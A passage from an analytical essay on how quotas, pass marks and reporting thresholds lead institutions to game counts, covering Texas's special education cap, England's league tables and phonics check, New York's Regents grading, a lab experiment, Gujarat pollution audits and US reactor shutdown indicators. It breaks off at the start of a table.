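Many pupils who would have been in special education instead got a lesser form of help under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973. The law entitles disabled pupils to accommodations in ordinary classes, such as extra time on tests or a seat near the teacher. These pupils did not count toward the 8.5 percent. Ballis and Heath found that Section 504 plans multiplied in Texas as special education shrank, while the number of plans nationally barely changed. One district's improvement plan listed Section 504 and central office review of every evaluation request as ways to reduce its special education numbers.

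Schools also kept children in Response to Intervention or in the state's dyslexia programme. Parents told the federal monitors that their children had spent years in these programmes before anyone evaluated them, and school officials had told several parents that their child's dyslexia was not "severe enough" to justify an evaluation.

This is *displacement*, but Ballis and Heath had Section 504 figures only for whole districts, so they could not tell how many children moved directly from one programme to the other. Districts where the plans grew quickly removed about twice as many pupils from special education as other districts did, yet high school completion among pupils with milder disabilities fell by only 0.3 percentage points there, against 2.6 points elsewhere. The plans may have limited the fall, although districts that expanded them may also have looked after struggling pupils better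 in other ways.

The federal monitors visited twelve districts, held five public meetings and read more than 400 online comments. In January 2018 they concluded that Texas had broken federal law by failing to make sure that districts found and evaluated all disabled children, failing to make a suitable free education available to them, and failing to supervise the districts properly. The monitors found no evidence that the districts with reduction plans had been putting the wrong children in special education. They attributed the whole statewide decline to the indicator. Interviews in twelve districts cannot establish that, but the written plans leave little doubt that the indicator caused some of the decline.

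### What losing special education did

Ballis and Heath followed 227,555 pupils who were already in special education in fifth grade between 1999–2000 and 2004–05. The indicator reached every district in the same year, so there was no unaffected district to use as a comparison. However, a district with 15 percent of its pupils in special education had much more to cut than one with 9 percent. Exposure also depended on a pupil's age. Those in fifth grade in 1999–2000 reached ninth grade before districts began to respond, while those in fifth grade in 2004–05 spent the next four years under the indicator.

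The study combines the two differences by multiplying the number of percentage points a district was above 8.5 percent by the share of those four years that a pupil spent under the indicator. It then estimates how outcomes changed as this product rose, controlling for lasting differences between districts, differences between year groups, and each pupil's disability and background. For a pupil who spent all four years under the indicator, each point above the limit raised the chance of leaving special education by 0.83 percentage points. The average district was 4.5 points above the limit, so the effect there was 3.7 percentage points (0.83 × 4.5).

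The table gives the estimated changes, in percentage points, for fully exposed pupils in an average district.

| Pupils, by status in fifth grade | In special education by ninth grade | Finished high school | Entered college |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in special education | −3.7 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Milder disabilities, mostly in ordinary classes | −4.3 | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Not in special education | −0.7 | −0.4 (not significant) | −0.9 |

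Pupils with severe or physical disabilities were no more likely to lose their places, and their graduation and college entry rates did not fall. If a local recession or a change in school quality had caused the other declines, it would probably have affected these pupils too.

To estimate the effect on a child who lost services, Ballis and Heath in effect divide the change in an outcome by the change in special education. For pupils with milder disabilities, 2.2 divided by 4.3 gives a fall of 52 percentage points in the chance of finishing high school, and the same method gives a fall of 38 points for college. These effects are very large but also very uncertain, as the standard errors imply a 95 percent range of roughly 16 to 88 points for high school and 3 to 73 for college.

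The division also assumes that the policy harmed pupils only by removing them from special education, which the last row of the table gives some reason to doubt. Among children who were not in special education in fifth grade, college entry also fell, by slightly more than their use of special education did. Ballis and Heath suggest that these children lost classroom aides or had more disruptive classmates, and that some would have needed special education later. If pupils who kept their places suffered from the same changes, the figures of 52 and 38 points are too high. The estimates in the table do not assume that removal was the only harm.

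Texas pupils in special education could graduate without passing the state's exit exam, so easier graduation rules could explain part of the result, as in Cohen's Chicago study. But completion fell most among pupils who would probably have taken the exam anyway. For exam failure to explain the whole drop in completion among pupils who had taken the ordinary tests in fourth grade, at least 56 percent of those removed from special education would have had to fail the exam, and the usual failure rate in that group was 29 percent.

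The cap did more harm to poorer children. Among pupils with milder disabilities, those eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches became about 5 percentage points more likely to lose their special education places, compared with 3 points for the rest, and college entry fell only among the eligible pupils. *Texas Special Education Cap's Associations With Disability Identification Disparities* (2023) compared Texas with neighbouring states and linked the cap to gaps in how often Black pupils and pupils still learning English were identified as having disabilities.

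The same monitoring system also discouraged districts from placing a disproportionate share of Black pupils in special education. In *Direct and Spillover Effects of Limiting Minority Student Access to Special Education*, Ballis and Heath found that this limit led to small gains in high school completion and college attainment for Black pupils. They suggest that some of those pupils had been in special education by mistake. Removal from special education therefore appears to help or harm a child depending on whether the child belonged there.

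The effects could differ even within a family. *Sibling Spillovers and Special Education Access* (Ballis, Dieckmann and Rosa, 2025) found that when one child became more likely to lose services, siblings in ordinary education did better in the long run. The evidence suggests this was mainly because parents changed how they divided their time and money between their children.

### After the indicator

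In late 2016, after a Houston Chronicle investigation, the Texas Education Agency announced that it would stop using the indicator to decide on interventions. A May 2017 state law banned any indicator based solely on the number or share of pupils in special education. The agency's 2018 draft plan described participation as declining "until the most recent years", so the decline ended at about the same time as the indicator. The timing is not exact, because the district with the corrective action plan had already risen back from 10 percent in 2013 to 12.2 percent in 2016, while the indicator was still in force.

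Children who had missed out on help waited a long time for redress. When the U.S. Department of Education later interviewed school staff, no district reported giving pupils extra help to make up for a late evaluation. In October 2020 the Texas Education Agency said it had corrected everything in the 2018 findings. Federal officials disagreed, and in a later letter the department still referred to the state's "longstanding noncompliance".

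### One course worth four exams

Pupils in England usually take exams called GCSEs at 16. For years, the government's school league tables reported how many pupils at each school got at least five passes at grades A* to C. Some vocational qualifications counted as up to four GCSEs, so a pupil who passed one worth four needed only one GCSE to reach five. Tes' *Technically on the right path* reports that the number of teenagers taking courses that counted as equivalent to GCSEs rose from 15,000 in 2004 to 575,000 in 2010.

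The government asked Professor Alison Wolf to review vocational education for young people. In the foreword to her report (Wolf, 2011), Education Secretary Michael Gove wrote that far too many pupils aged 14 to 16 were taking courses of little or no value because performance tables rewarded schools for offering them.

The reforms that followed the Wolf Review changed the 2014 tables in three ways, which FFT Education Datalab, a research group that studies English schools, sets out:

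- Many qualifications stopped counting altogether.
- Each remaining qualification counted as one GCSE at most.
- Only two qualifications other than GCSEs could count for each pupil.

The government raised the limit from two to three in 2016. This cap on counted results applies to each pupil separately, so schools do not compete for places as they would under a district-wide cap.

To measure the effect, FFT Education Datalab picked out the 13 percent of pupils most likely to have taken qualifications that no longer counted. They tended to be poorer and to have scored low in primary school. The 2012 year group finished these exams before the reform, and the 2014 group was the first under it.

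| Most affected pupils | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| GCSE entries per pupil | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Entries per pupil in qualifications that stopped counting | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| All entries per pupil | 11.6 | 10.6 |
| Average points per GCSE | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| Average points per entry, all qualifications | 36.7 | 35.2 |
| At least five A*–C passes or equivalent | 72% | 61% |

The researchers recalculated the 2014 results to match the earlier years, so the 11-point fall in the last row reflects a change in the courses pupils took, not in how points were added up. In 2012 these pupils averaged 38.6 points in the qualifications that later stopped counting, a full grade (six points) above their GCSE results. When they switched to GCSEs, their GCSE grades hardly changed, but their overall average fell by a quarter of a grade. The share who got five good passes including English and mathematics, where vocational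 courses had less room to help, barely changed.

Much of the old pass rate therefore came from the generous terms on which vocational courses counted. This differs from pure strategic reclassification because the pupils really did spend their time on different courses. In *The impact of accountability reforms on the Key Stage 4 curriculum*, Parameshwaran and Thomson (2015) used national records from 2005 to 2014 and also found that schools responded to changes in the tables.

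### Did the pupils gain?

If the old courses had little value, pupils should have lost nothing by dropping them and might have gained from the GCSEs. *The impact of the Wolf reforms on education outcomes for lower-attaining pupils* (Burgess and Thomson, 2019) is the peer-reviewed evaluation of that question. A summary of it, FFT Education Datalab's *Crying Wolf part two* (2019), reports that the affected pupils chose much the same studies after 16 as earlier year groups had. By 18, 75 percent had the equivalent of five good GCSEs, still 6 to 7 points lower than before the reform. The researchers found no evidence in these results that the reforms had helped lower-attaining pupils.

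*Post-16 pathways to employment for lower attaining pupils* (Bibby, Gorman and colleagues, 2024) followed the same year groups to age 21. The gap at that level had narrowed to 5 points, and the share with higher qualifications was 35.1 percent both before and after the reform. The employment results depend on how the researchers treat people who disappear from the records. If these people count as not working, the share in steady work at 21 fell from 68.3 percent of the 2012 group to 66.6 percent of the 2014 group. If they are left out, it rose from 71.3 to 73.3 percent. Employment among the affected pupils worsened by between half a point and one point compared with similar pupils at schools that the reform hardly touched. These differences are too small, and the data too incomplete, to show that the reform had much effect on job prospects.

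Some schools may have dropped useful courses along with the poor ones. According to IPPR, a British think tank, the government cut the number of vocational qualifications that counted in the school league tables by 96 percent, to 125. A year after the announcement, in a survey for IPPR's *The impact of league table reform on vocational education in schools*, 60 percent of the school leaders who responded had reduced their vocational courses at this level or planned to. Two-thirds of those making cuts gave the tables as the reason. Bibby and colleagues add that before the reform many of these pupils had attended a local college for part of their course, which prepared them to move there at 16.

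### The computer licence

The reform limited a vocational course to the value of one GCSE, but some courses took far less teaching than a GCSE. The European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL), a certificate in using ordinary office software, still counted as one GCSE. Critics said that a school could teach it in three days, whereas GCSE courses take two years. Phillips, a reporter for Schools Week, found that entries had risen by more than 2,000 percent in a year, and that people were urging school leaders to enter "vulnerable" pupils to make sure they reached five passes. Staufenberg, in *Fast-track ECDL IT qualification pass rate soars by 350%*, later reported 117,200 certificates, up nearly 350 percent in twelve months. That increase is in the number of certificates, although the headline calls it the pass rate.

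School inspectors raised concerns about gaming, and in March 2017 the government announced that the certificate would no longer count from 2018. FFT Education Datalab's *Some MATs look to have been hit hard by the withdrawal* (2018) gives as reasons that the certificate took few teaching hours for something that counted as a whole GCSE, and that its grades were out of line with the same pupils' GCSE results. Its use had also varied enormously between the trusts that run groups of schools, which suggests that managers' decisions mattered more than pupils' interests. Tes reported that some schools had already begun teaching it to pupils whose results would no longer count.

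By then the main measure in the tables was Progress 8, which compares pupils' results across eight subjects with those of pupils who had similar scores at 11. The average score fell from 0.20 in 2017 to −0.04 in 2018 at schools that had entered at least 90 percent of their pupils for the certificate in 2017, according to Schools Week's *Progress 8 scores plummet at schools that used controversial ECDL qualification*. Progress 8 divides each pupil's total by ten, because English and mathematics count double, so a fall of 0.24 is equivalent to every pupil losing 2.4 grades in one subject. The average fell by 0.15 at schools that had entered 80 to 89 percent. Some of these schools probably had a lucky year in 2017 and would have scored lower in 2018 anyway, but the larger fall among the heaviest users suggests that the certificate was also a factor.

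Schools then rushed to another computing qualification, according to Schools Week's *Schools turn to new IT course in droves after ECDL scrapped*. Registrations rose from 7,769 to more than 14,000 in a year. The article gives these as numbers of schools, but England has only a few thousand secondary schools, so they are probably numbers of pupils. The exam body ran out of capacity and turned schools away. One school leader complained that this gave an unfair advantage to the schools that had got in.

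### Filling the limit

Texas's statewide special education rate settled almost exactly at the 8.5 percent cap, but a statewide average can be at the cap when few districts are. In 2016 the three districts that federal monitors described in detail were at 7.8, 10 and 12.2 percent. Districts below the cap also had no reason to rise to it, since putting another pupil in special education added cost without improving their score. A better sign that districts responded to the cap would be a cluster of formerly higher districts just under 8.5 percent, and perhaps just under 11 and 15 percent.

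English schools had a reason to fill their places, because each vocational pass could raise a pupil's total. FFT Education Datalab's figures allow a rough check of whether they did. In 2012 the most affected pupils averaged 11.6 entries each, including 4.9 GCSEs and 4.6 qualifications that later stopped counting. If those categories do not overlap, the other 2.1 entries were in qualifications that would still count. The same subtraction for 2014 gives 3.0. Schools therefore seem to have moved some pupils into vocational courses that still counted, as well as into GCSEs. The averages do not show how many pupils took exactly two of these courses, but the later rush for computing certificates suggests that schools saw unfilled places as an opportunity.

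Displacement had very different consequences in the two places. An English pupil who gave up a vocational course took another course instead, and the school could still teach the old one if it accepted that the result would not count. A Texas child left out of special education could lose an aide, small-group teaching and a legal right to an individual plan. Federal law sets no limit on how many children may qualify, so districts had a duty to serve every child who met the definition, including those they turned away to stay under 8.5 percent.

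## Cutoffs studied through score distributions and experiments

A Texas district with 8.4 percent of its pupils in special education may have turned children away to keep the share that low, or it may have had only that many disabled pupils. The effect of a cutoff is easier to detect in exam scores, because many thousands of pupils take the same paper and their scores should form a smooth curve. Bunching at the pass mark therefore stands out.

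### The New York Regents exams

High school pupils in New York State take Regents exams, scored from 0 to 100, and have to pass five core ones to graduate. For years pupils needed at least 55 on each for the most basic diploma and 65 for a more prestigious one, until the state phased out the lower standard for most pupils. Teachers at the pupil's own school graded the papers. State guidelines required them to grade a mathematics or science paper a second time if it scored between 60 and 64, but not if it had only just reached 65.

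In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied 1.6 million core exams that about 515,000 New York City pupils took between 2003–04 and 2009–10. They kept only each pupil's first attempt because pupils who retake an exam until they pass would also create a pile-up of scores. They then used the bunching method to compare actual scores near 55 and 65 with a fitted curve.

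Researchers usually have to judge how wide a gap to leave around each threshold, but here the grading rules implied how far a teacher could move a score. In mathematics and science, a teacher can usually add just the points a pupil lacks, so the extra passes should be at exactly 65. In English, one more point on an essay typically adds four points to the final score, turning a 63 into a 67, so the extra passes should be spread over several scores. The scores followed both patterns, and about as many exams were missing below each pass mark as were extra above it.

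Teachers lifted an estimated 5.7 percent of all core exams, or about 93,000 exams, over a pass mark. They raised an estimated 43.9 percent of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short.

Teachers seem to have added a point mainly when it would produce a pass. The best innocent explanation is that the second grading corrected mistakes, but graders doing that would sometimes have taken points away, and they would not have stopped so often at exactly 65. On the English exam, one extra essay point takes a paper from 60 to 64, which is still a fail. If graders had been correcting harsh marking wherever they found it, they would have moved some of those papers up, partly filling the gap at 64. Instead, the gap there was, if anything, larger than at 61 to 63. Scores were smooth on the tests that New York City pupils took in grades 3 to 8, which also had important pass marks but which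 the state graded centrally.

Pupils could not have produced the pattern themselves, because they never saw the chart that converts points on the paper into a final score.

Teachers also preferred to raise scores where grading was a matter of judgement. The chemistry exam of June 2001 had only multiple-choice questions, so raising a score meant changing or filling in an answer. The score distribution still jumped at 55 and 65, but much less than on similar exams with written answers. This fits the idea that people exaggerate more when the exaggeration is easier to defend, as a generous essay mark is far easier to defend than an altered answer sheet.

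### Whose scores rose, and why

Raising near-miss scores was common across the city's high schools. Teachers raised about 24 percent of near misses in a school near the bottom of the range and about 56 percent in one near the top. School size and pupils' backgrounds explained little of the difference, and the particular teachers mattered more. When all of a subject's teachers stayed from 2004–06 to 2007–09, the later rate of raising scores moved almost one for one with the earlier rate, but when all of them had left, the earlier rate predicted almost nothing about the later one.

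Black and Hispanic pupils had more of their exams raised overall because more of their scores fell near a pass mark. But a given near miss was somewhat less likely to become a pass if the pupil was Black or Hispanic, or had a record of bad behaviour or many absences. Within the same school, teachers were more generous to well-behaved pupils, so they were evidently considering what they knew about the pupil as well as the answers.

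To test whether teachers were protecting their schools, Dee and colleagues compared what share of near misses teachers raised under more pressure and under less.

| Comparison | More pressure | Less pressure |
|---|---|---|
| After and before federal and city school ratings | 42.4% | 60.0% |
| Schools that missed AYP and schools that met it | 44.1% | 43.8% |
| Schools with a city grade of D or F and schools with A or B | 43.4% | 42.1% |
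| Schools in a bonus scheme tied partly to Regents results and schools outside it | 41.3% | 44.2% |

The last comparison is the most convincing because an experimenter assigned schools to the bonus scheme at random. The scheme offered up to $3,000 for each unionised staff member if the school met its target, and teachers in those schools raised slightly fewer scores than teachers elsewhere. The comparison over time is weaker because the pass mark of 55 was losing its importance in the same years. The AYP comparison is also weaker because a school that missed AYP may have been one pass short of its target or fifty, and only a school one pass short had much to gain from one more pass.

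Still, teachers were raising scores at a high rate before any of these systems existed. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers most likely wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. Teachers also raised scores on optional exams in physics, chemistry and advanced mathematics, so they weren't only trying to help pupils graduate.

Other cheating does respond to pressure on schools. Dee and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which Jacob and Levitt found manipulated scores in about 5 percent of Chicago elementary classrooms. The frequency responded strongly to small changes in incentives. New York's teachers may have been less sensitive to pressure because they had a long-standing custom of looking at near misses again and an official instruction to do so.

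Whether teachers act out of sympathy for students matters in designing a cap, because a cap reduces only what the school gains. Under the old federal rule, a student who passed the alternate assessment still received a passing score even if the cap kept the district from counting it. A teacher who wanted her to pass would have had the same reason to move her to that test with or without the cap.

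### Ending the second grading

In February 2011 the Wall Street Journal published an exposé of the scores, and the New York Times followed two weeks later. That May the state's Board of Regents ordered schools to stop regrading exams that scored just below a cutoff. In October it ruled that from January 2013 teachers could no longer grade their own students' state exams. New York City started early with a pilot in which teachers at central sites graded some of the 2012 exams. For the June exams, 164 of about 330 high schools took part. City officials had not used a formula to pick these schools, and their students' earlier scores were similar to those at other schools.

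The table shows the share of near misses at 65 that teachers raised on the June exams.

| Year | Schools in the June 2012 pilot | Other schools | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73.2% | 62.4% | Own school grades, near misses graded twice |
| 2011 | 17.2% | 13.0% | Own school grades, once only |
| 2012 | 0.4% | 12.3% | Outside grading for pilot schools only |

The order to grade only once cut manipulation by about four-fifths in a single year. Outside grading removed the rest, starting with the pilot schools in 2012, where the remaining 0.4 percent is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Manipulation in the other schools stayed about the same that year and disappeared when they joined in 2013.

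The evidence for outside grading is strong because the two groups of schools worked under the same state rules in 2012 and differed in who did the grading. The evidence for the 2011 order is weaker because it applied to every school at once, three months after two national newspapers had embarrassed them, and fear of exposure may explain part of its apparent effect. No school tried outside grading while the second grading was still in force, so the effect of outside grading under those conditions is unknown.

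### What a raised score did for the pupil

Because nobody can tell which individual pupils had their scores raised, Dee and colleagues compared pupils who scored in the range around 65 before and after the reforms. They used pupils with safely higher scores to allow for other changes over time. After the reforms, the share in that range who passed at the first attempt fell by 27.2 percentage points, and the share who graduated fell by 4.6. Dividing the second figure by the first gives their estimate that, for pupils whose result changed, a raised score made graduation 16.7 percentage points more likely.

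A raised score also made pupils 9.8 percentage points less likely to complete the courses for the state's advanced diploma. That estimate is much less certain, with a margin of error about as large as the effect. A plausible reason for the effect is that a pupil who narrowly fails algebra has to study it again unless the teacher adds two points to the score. Raised scores cut retaking within two years by about 70 percentage points, and the chance of scoring 75 or more in that time by 14 percentage points. The loss of advanced courses was mainly in mathematics, among pupils near the pass mark in algebra.

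Dee and colleagues combine these estimates to describe what happened to pupils who failed only because teachers had stopped raising scores. Of every 100, about 50 retook the exam, passed and graduated with an ordinary diploma. Another 23 never passed, but would not have graduated anyway. About 17 missed a diploma that a raised score would have given them, and about 10 retook the exam and went on to advanced courses they would otherwise have skipped.

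The effect on graduation was still 15.6 percentage points after six years, so the lost diplomas were not just delayed. Across the city, the old practice had produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year. It had also narrowed the Black-white graduation gap by about half a percentage point, even though each Black pupil's near miss was treated less generously.

This assumes that graduation rates for pupils near the pass mark and pupils safely above it would have changed in parallel without the reforms. The two rates had moved together for years beforehand, which supports the assumption. The figures can't show whether a diploma helped people later in life, or whether employers trusted diplomas less because some pupils had received a little help.

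### England hides the pass mark

In England, almost all six-year-olds in state schools take the phonics screening check. Each child reads 40 words aloud to a teacher, who decides whether each answer is right. Half are real words and half are invented ones such as "strom", which a child can read only by sounding out the letters. In the check's first two years, 2012 and 2013, teachers knew in advance that the pass mark was 32. Scores spiked at that mark in both years, according to the Department for Education's *Phonics screening check and national curriculum assessments at key stage 1* (2014).

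The spike was large in 2012, when 7 percent of pupils scored 32 and just under 2 percent scored 31. The Department for Education suggested that teachers may have given borderline pupils the benefit of the doubt "consciously or unconsciously". A six-year-old's attempt at an invented word can be hard to judge, and a teacher may honestly hear it as correct.

The department estimated in two ways how many pupils would have passed without the spike. In the first, it removed the scores from 26 to 35 and drew a smooth line across the gap, which lowered the pass rate from 58 to 54 percent. In the second, it predicted each borderline child's chance of passing from characteristics such as age, sex and special needs, and counted the child as a pass if the chance was above half. This gave a pass rate of 46 percent. This counting rule is poor. If 100 borderline children each had a 45 percent chance, about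 45 should pass, but the rule would count none. The estimate of 54 percent is more believable, though the department described it as only indicative and called the second approach more statistically robust.

After the second spike, the government decided to keep the pass mark secret until schools had given the check. Under the timetable in the Standards and Testing Agency's *2014 Key stage 1 Assessment and reporting arrangements* (2013), schools gave the check in the week of 16 June, head teachers signed a declaration by 27 June, and the government published the mark on 30 June. That year's results had no spike at 32.

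However, the pass rate rose from 69 percent in 2013 to 74 percent in 2014, and reached 82 percent by 2018. Teachers were probably getting better at preparing children for the check, which could easily hide the few points lost when the reform curbed generous marking. If such marking had added four points in 2013, as it seems to have done in 2012, the underlying improvement in 2014 was nine points instead of five.

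Keeping the mark secret did little to hide it, because it stayed at 32 every year until 2026 and teachers could guess it from the previous year's. Schools Week later reported that scores still rose steeply around 32, although less than in the first two years, and quoted a teachers' union adviser who said that "something dodgy is going on". Tes described the new distribution as smoother. Both descriptions would be consistent with some teachers guessing the mark and others not trying to.

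The Department for Education's *Phonics screening check attainment* records that the pass mark changed for the first time in 2026, to 31. The change provides a test, because teachers who were aiming for the old pass mark from memory would have pushed children up to 32, one mark more than they needed. Any remaining bump in the scores should therefore be at 32 instead of 31.

Schools also still hold the scores when the threshold mark is published. In 2014 they had until the end of term to submit results, and in 2025 they had almost four weeks after the mark was published, according to the *2025 phonics screening check assessment and reporting arrangements*. A teacher could use that time to change a 31 to a 32, but she would have to alter a record of what a child had said, which is harder to excuse than giving the child the benefit of the doubt during the check.

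Failing the check has mild consequences. The child gets more help and retakes it a year later, and FFT Education Datalab found that 92 percent of pupils who scored 31 in 2023 passed the following year. The government doesn't publish individual schools' results. Teachers still rounded scores up, which adds to the evidence from New York that a cutoff can distort scores even without league tables.

### Missing a goal by one word

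In schools, it is hard to separate the effect of a target from everything else teachers care about. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested the effect of a target directly on 154 undergraduates. In each of seven rounds, the students had one minute to make as many words as they could from a new set of seven letters. One group was told only to do its best. A second had a goal of nine words a round, which about one person in ten had managed in a pilot, but no payment for meeting it. A third had the same goal and could earn $2 each time they met it.

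Afterwards the students checked their own work with a Scrabble dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made at least nine valid words. Those who could earn money paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills and returned the rest. The experimenters left the room, and the students didn't write their names on anything. But each student had a unique set of letters in an extra final round, which let the researchers match each student's claims to the words they had written without knowing who the student was.

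Students with a goal falsely claimed success in an average of 11 percent of the rounds they had missed (13 percent with money at stake and 8 percent without), compared with 3 percent for students who had only tried their best. Schweitzer and colleagues found that false claims were especially common when people had fallen just short. They had expected this, reasoning that a small lie is easier to justify to oneself and that a narrow miss is more painful to admit than a wide one.

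Honest mistakes could explain a little of the near-miss result. Someone who writes nine words, one of them invalid, may believe she reached the goal, while someone who writes five cannot. This is less likely because the students had dictionaries and at least 25 minutes to check.

The goal had less effect on performance. Students with a goal and a reward averaged 6.2 valid words a round, those with only a goal averaged 5.8, and the others averaged 5.5, but these differences were not statistically significant. The one-minute rounds may have been too short for extra effort to matter.

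The result for the unpaid goal is relevant to the proposal to lower the stakes instead of imposing a cap. Students with a goal lied less often without the $2, but removing the money closed only about half of the gap between them and the students with no goal. Students in all three groups still reported most of their failures truthfully, even though they were completely anonymous and could see nobody checking. A single session with undergraduates and small sums can show that a goal with no money attached tempts some people to lie, but not how often professionals with careers to protect would do so.

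### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their emissions, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment that changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

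Under the ordinary system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, while true emissions were typically higher. The Regents scores bunched in the same way, but here the researchers could compare the reports with actual pollution, so they did not need a fitted curve to work out what honest reports would have looked like.

The new arrangement made auditors report more truthfully and greatly reduced the share of plants that they falsely certified as within the limit. The plants then cut their emissions. This drop matters most, because truthful reports alone might not have reduced pollution. It also supports the prediction that companies turn from concealment to prevention once concealment becomes harder.

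The treatment changed assignment, pay and checking together, so its overall success doesn't show how much each part contributed. A regulator who copied only the cheapest part might see a much smaller effect. The response also depended on someone acting on the reports, or at least on plants expecting that.

### Using these remedies on a cap

Keeping a pass mark secret has almost no drawbacks, except that parents learn the result later. It works because a teacher who doesn't know the mark can't tell which child needs one more point. Keeping a cap secret from an official would be less useful, since she would still know which pupils were the easiest to move.

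In the ten-pupil model, suppose the official knows only that the cap will be three, four or five places, with equal chances. Her fourth pass has a two-in-three chance of counting, so its average value is 4.3. That exceeds its cost of 4, so she moves a fourth pupil. Her fifth has a one-in-three chance of counting, so its average value is only 2.2, below its cost of 5, and she stops at four. If she knew the cap each time, she would also move four pupils on average. Secrecy therefore doesn't increase the average number of pupils she moves, and it leaves districts unable to plan.

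Keeping the running total secret is more promising. If an IEP team doesn't know whether its district is at 0.9 or 1.1 percent, that figure can't sway its decision about a child. Rhode Island did nearly the opposite when it told districts how many pupils would put them at exactly 1.0 percent.

New York's order to grade only once also took little effort, and a similar fix is possible for school records. California's schools could correct pupils' details after seeing their results, and as with the second grading, schools with disappointing results had the most reason to check again. A state could close the records before it releases results, or send reviewers to equal samples of schools on both sides of the cutoff. Closing the records would leave some real errors in place, as ending the second grading presumably did for a few pupils with an unfairly low 64. Reviewing schools on both sides takes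 more work but corrects errors in either direction.

Outside grading had more effect than the order alone, even though the graders knew the pass mark. It requires central sites and teachers' time, and it loses what the pupils' own teachers know about them. Part of that loss is intended, since this knowledge had worked against pupils with many absences. But strict grading did the most harm to pupils who would otherwise have graduated. Dee and colleagues cite similar evidence from Romania, where cameras in exam rooms reduced both cheating and poor pupils' access to college. If a state thinks those pupils deserve diplomas, it can lower the pass mark for everyone, which is fairer than relying on each grader's sympathy.

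Disability decisions are harder to hand to outsiders than essay grading, because a stranger cannot tell from a test booklet whether a child needs extensive individual teaching. Staff from another district could give a second opinion on a sample of files, without knowing how close the first district was to its cap. This would provide an outside check while leaving the decision with people who know the child.

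An independent audit transfers best in principle, because it examines the case itself and works with either a cap or a threshold. It is also the most expensive remedy, since it requires finding auditors, paying them from a source the audited party doesn't control and checking their work. The Gujarat auditors measured a physical quantity, but an auditor of alternate assessments must apply a definition that two careful psychologists may interpret differently. An audit would therefore catch a file with no evidence more reliably than a doubtful judgement. Plants could also respond by polluting less, whereas a school cannot make a child's disability less severe.

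The case for a cap is weaker where auditors can tell good placements from bad ones. If a district gives the alternate assessment to 1.4 percent of its pupils and its files support every placement, there is nothing a cap should correct. If auditors find that a third of the placements are wrong, the state can reverse those and leave the rest unchanged.

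## Counts of accidents in nuclear power, workplaces and automated vehicles

Unlike schools, which want their passes counted, companies that run reactors, factories or fleets of automated cars would rather not have their accidents counted. These accidents are easier to audit than disability decisions in one respect, because instruments record a reactor's power and the moment of a crash. People still decide which category an event belongs in, and sometimes the event is itself a worker's decision to stop something dangerous.

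### Reactor shutdowns and colour bands

Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has rated reactors partly by performance indicators that the operators calculate and submit every quarter. The NRC writes the counting rules jointly with the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. Operators used the edition described here, NEI (2013), until a revised one replaced it at the end of 2024, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*.

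A *scram* is the rapid shutdown of a reactor, for instance by inserting its control rods. The main indicator covers unplanned scrams in the past four quarters, whether an automatic system or an operator started them:

indicator = unplanned scrams × 7,000 ÷ hours of operation

A reactor that is available 80 percent of the time runs for about 7,000 hours a year. The result determines the reactor's colour.

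| Colour | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 3.0 or fewer | Ordinary inspections |
| White | More than 3.0 | Increased regulatory response |
| Yellow | More than 6.0 | Required regulatory response |
| Red | More than 25.0 | Unacceptable performance |

A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours and had three scrams scores 2.6 and is rated green. A fourth scram raises the score to 3.5 and changes the rating to white, which can bring more inspections. The rating stays white after the fifth and sixth scrams and changes to yellow after the seventh. The operator therefore gains most by keeping the fourth or seventh scram out of the count, as in the earlier example of a single penalty at five incidents.

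### The 72-hour rule

Another indicator counts unplanned changes in power of more than 20 percent of full power. A reactor is rated white above 6.0 such changes per 7,000 hours, and there is no yellow or red band. A power reduction made to deal with a fault is unplanned if operators start it less than 72 hours after discovering the fault, however much planning they did. NEI chose 72 hours because staff typically need that long to assess a fault and to prepare and approve the repair.

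Suppose operators find a leaking pump at 9 a.m. on Monday and have to cut power by 30 percent to repair it. The cut counts if they start it at 8 a.m. on Thursday, but not if they start it at 10 a.m. Operators can also avoid a count by cutting power by only 19 percent, or by claiming to have found the leak earlier than they did. They must keep evidence, such as logs or meeting minutes, of when they found the leak and when they started the cut. This makes it risky to report a false discovery time, but operators can still wait to make the cut.

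Waiting may be sensible, since a well-prepared repair is safer than a rushed one. But it is harmful if staff run a plant with a worrying fault for an extra day just to keep a reported count down. Because the records show when each fault was found and when the power cut began, the NRC could look for a cluster of cuts that began just after the 72nd hour.

Some exclusions depend on the operator's preparation. If jellyfish clog a plant's water intake every summer, the operator can exclude the resulting power reduction from the count only if it has taken specific steps against them, such as monitoring the water and writing a procedure for jellyfish. A general emergency procedure isn't enough.

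The 20 percent line has also caused disputes. In 2026 the NRC received a question about the Hatch plant in Georgia, where a sudden cut had taken a reactor from 99.9 to 80.3 percent of full power, a drop of 19.6 points. Over the next few hours power drifted down to about 78.0 percent, for a total drop of 21.9 points, because xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, builds up after a reduction in power. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) records the industry's argument that the drift should not count. The question was still on the NRC's *Public Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July. The classification depends on when the event ended, which instruments cannot determine. A single drop of 19.6 points is not evidence that anyone aimed for it.

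The choice of instrument can also affect the count. The NRC's *FAQs by PI* records an older dispute in which one of the agency's regional offices objected to judging a fast change by power averaged over 15 minutes. If power falls by 25 points for five minutes and then recovers, the 15-minute average falls by only about 8.

### Asking for an event to be left out

When an operator and the NRC's inspector at the plant disagree about an event, the operator can submit a "frequently asked question" (FAQ) to the NRC. Many FAQs concern a single event. NRC staff and industry representatives discuss each question at public meetings, and the NRC approves the answer. The NRC's *Archived FAQs* include rulings for and against operators.

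| Event | Counted as an unplanned scram? | Reason |
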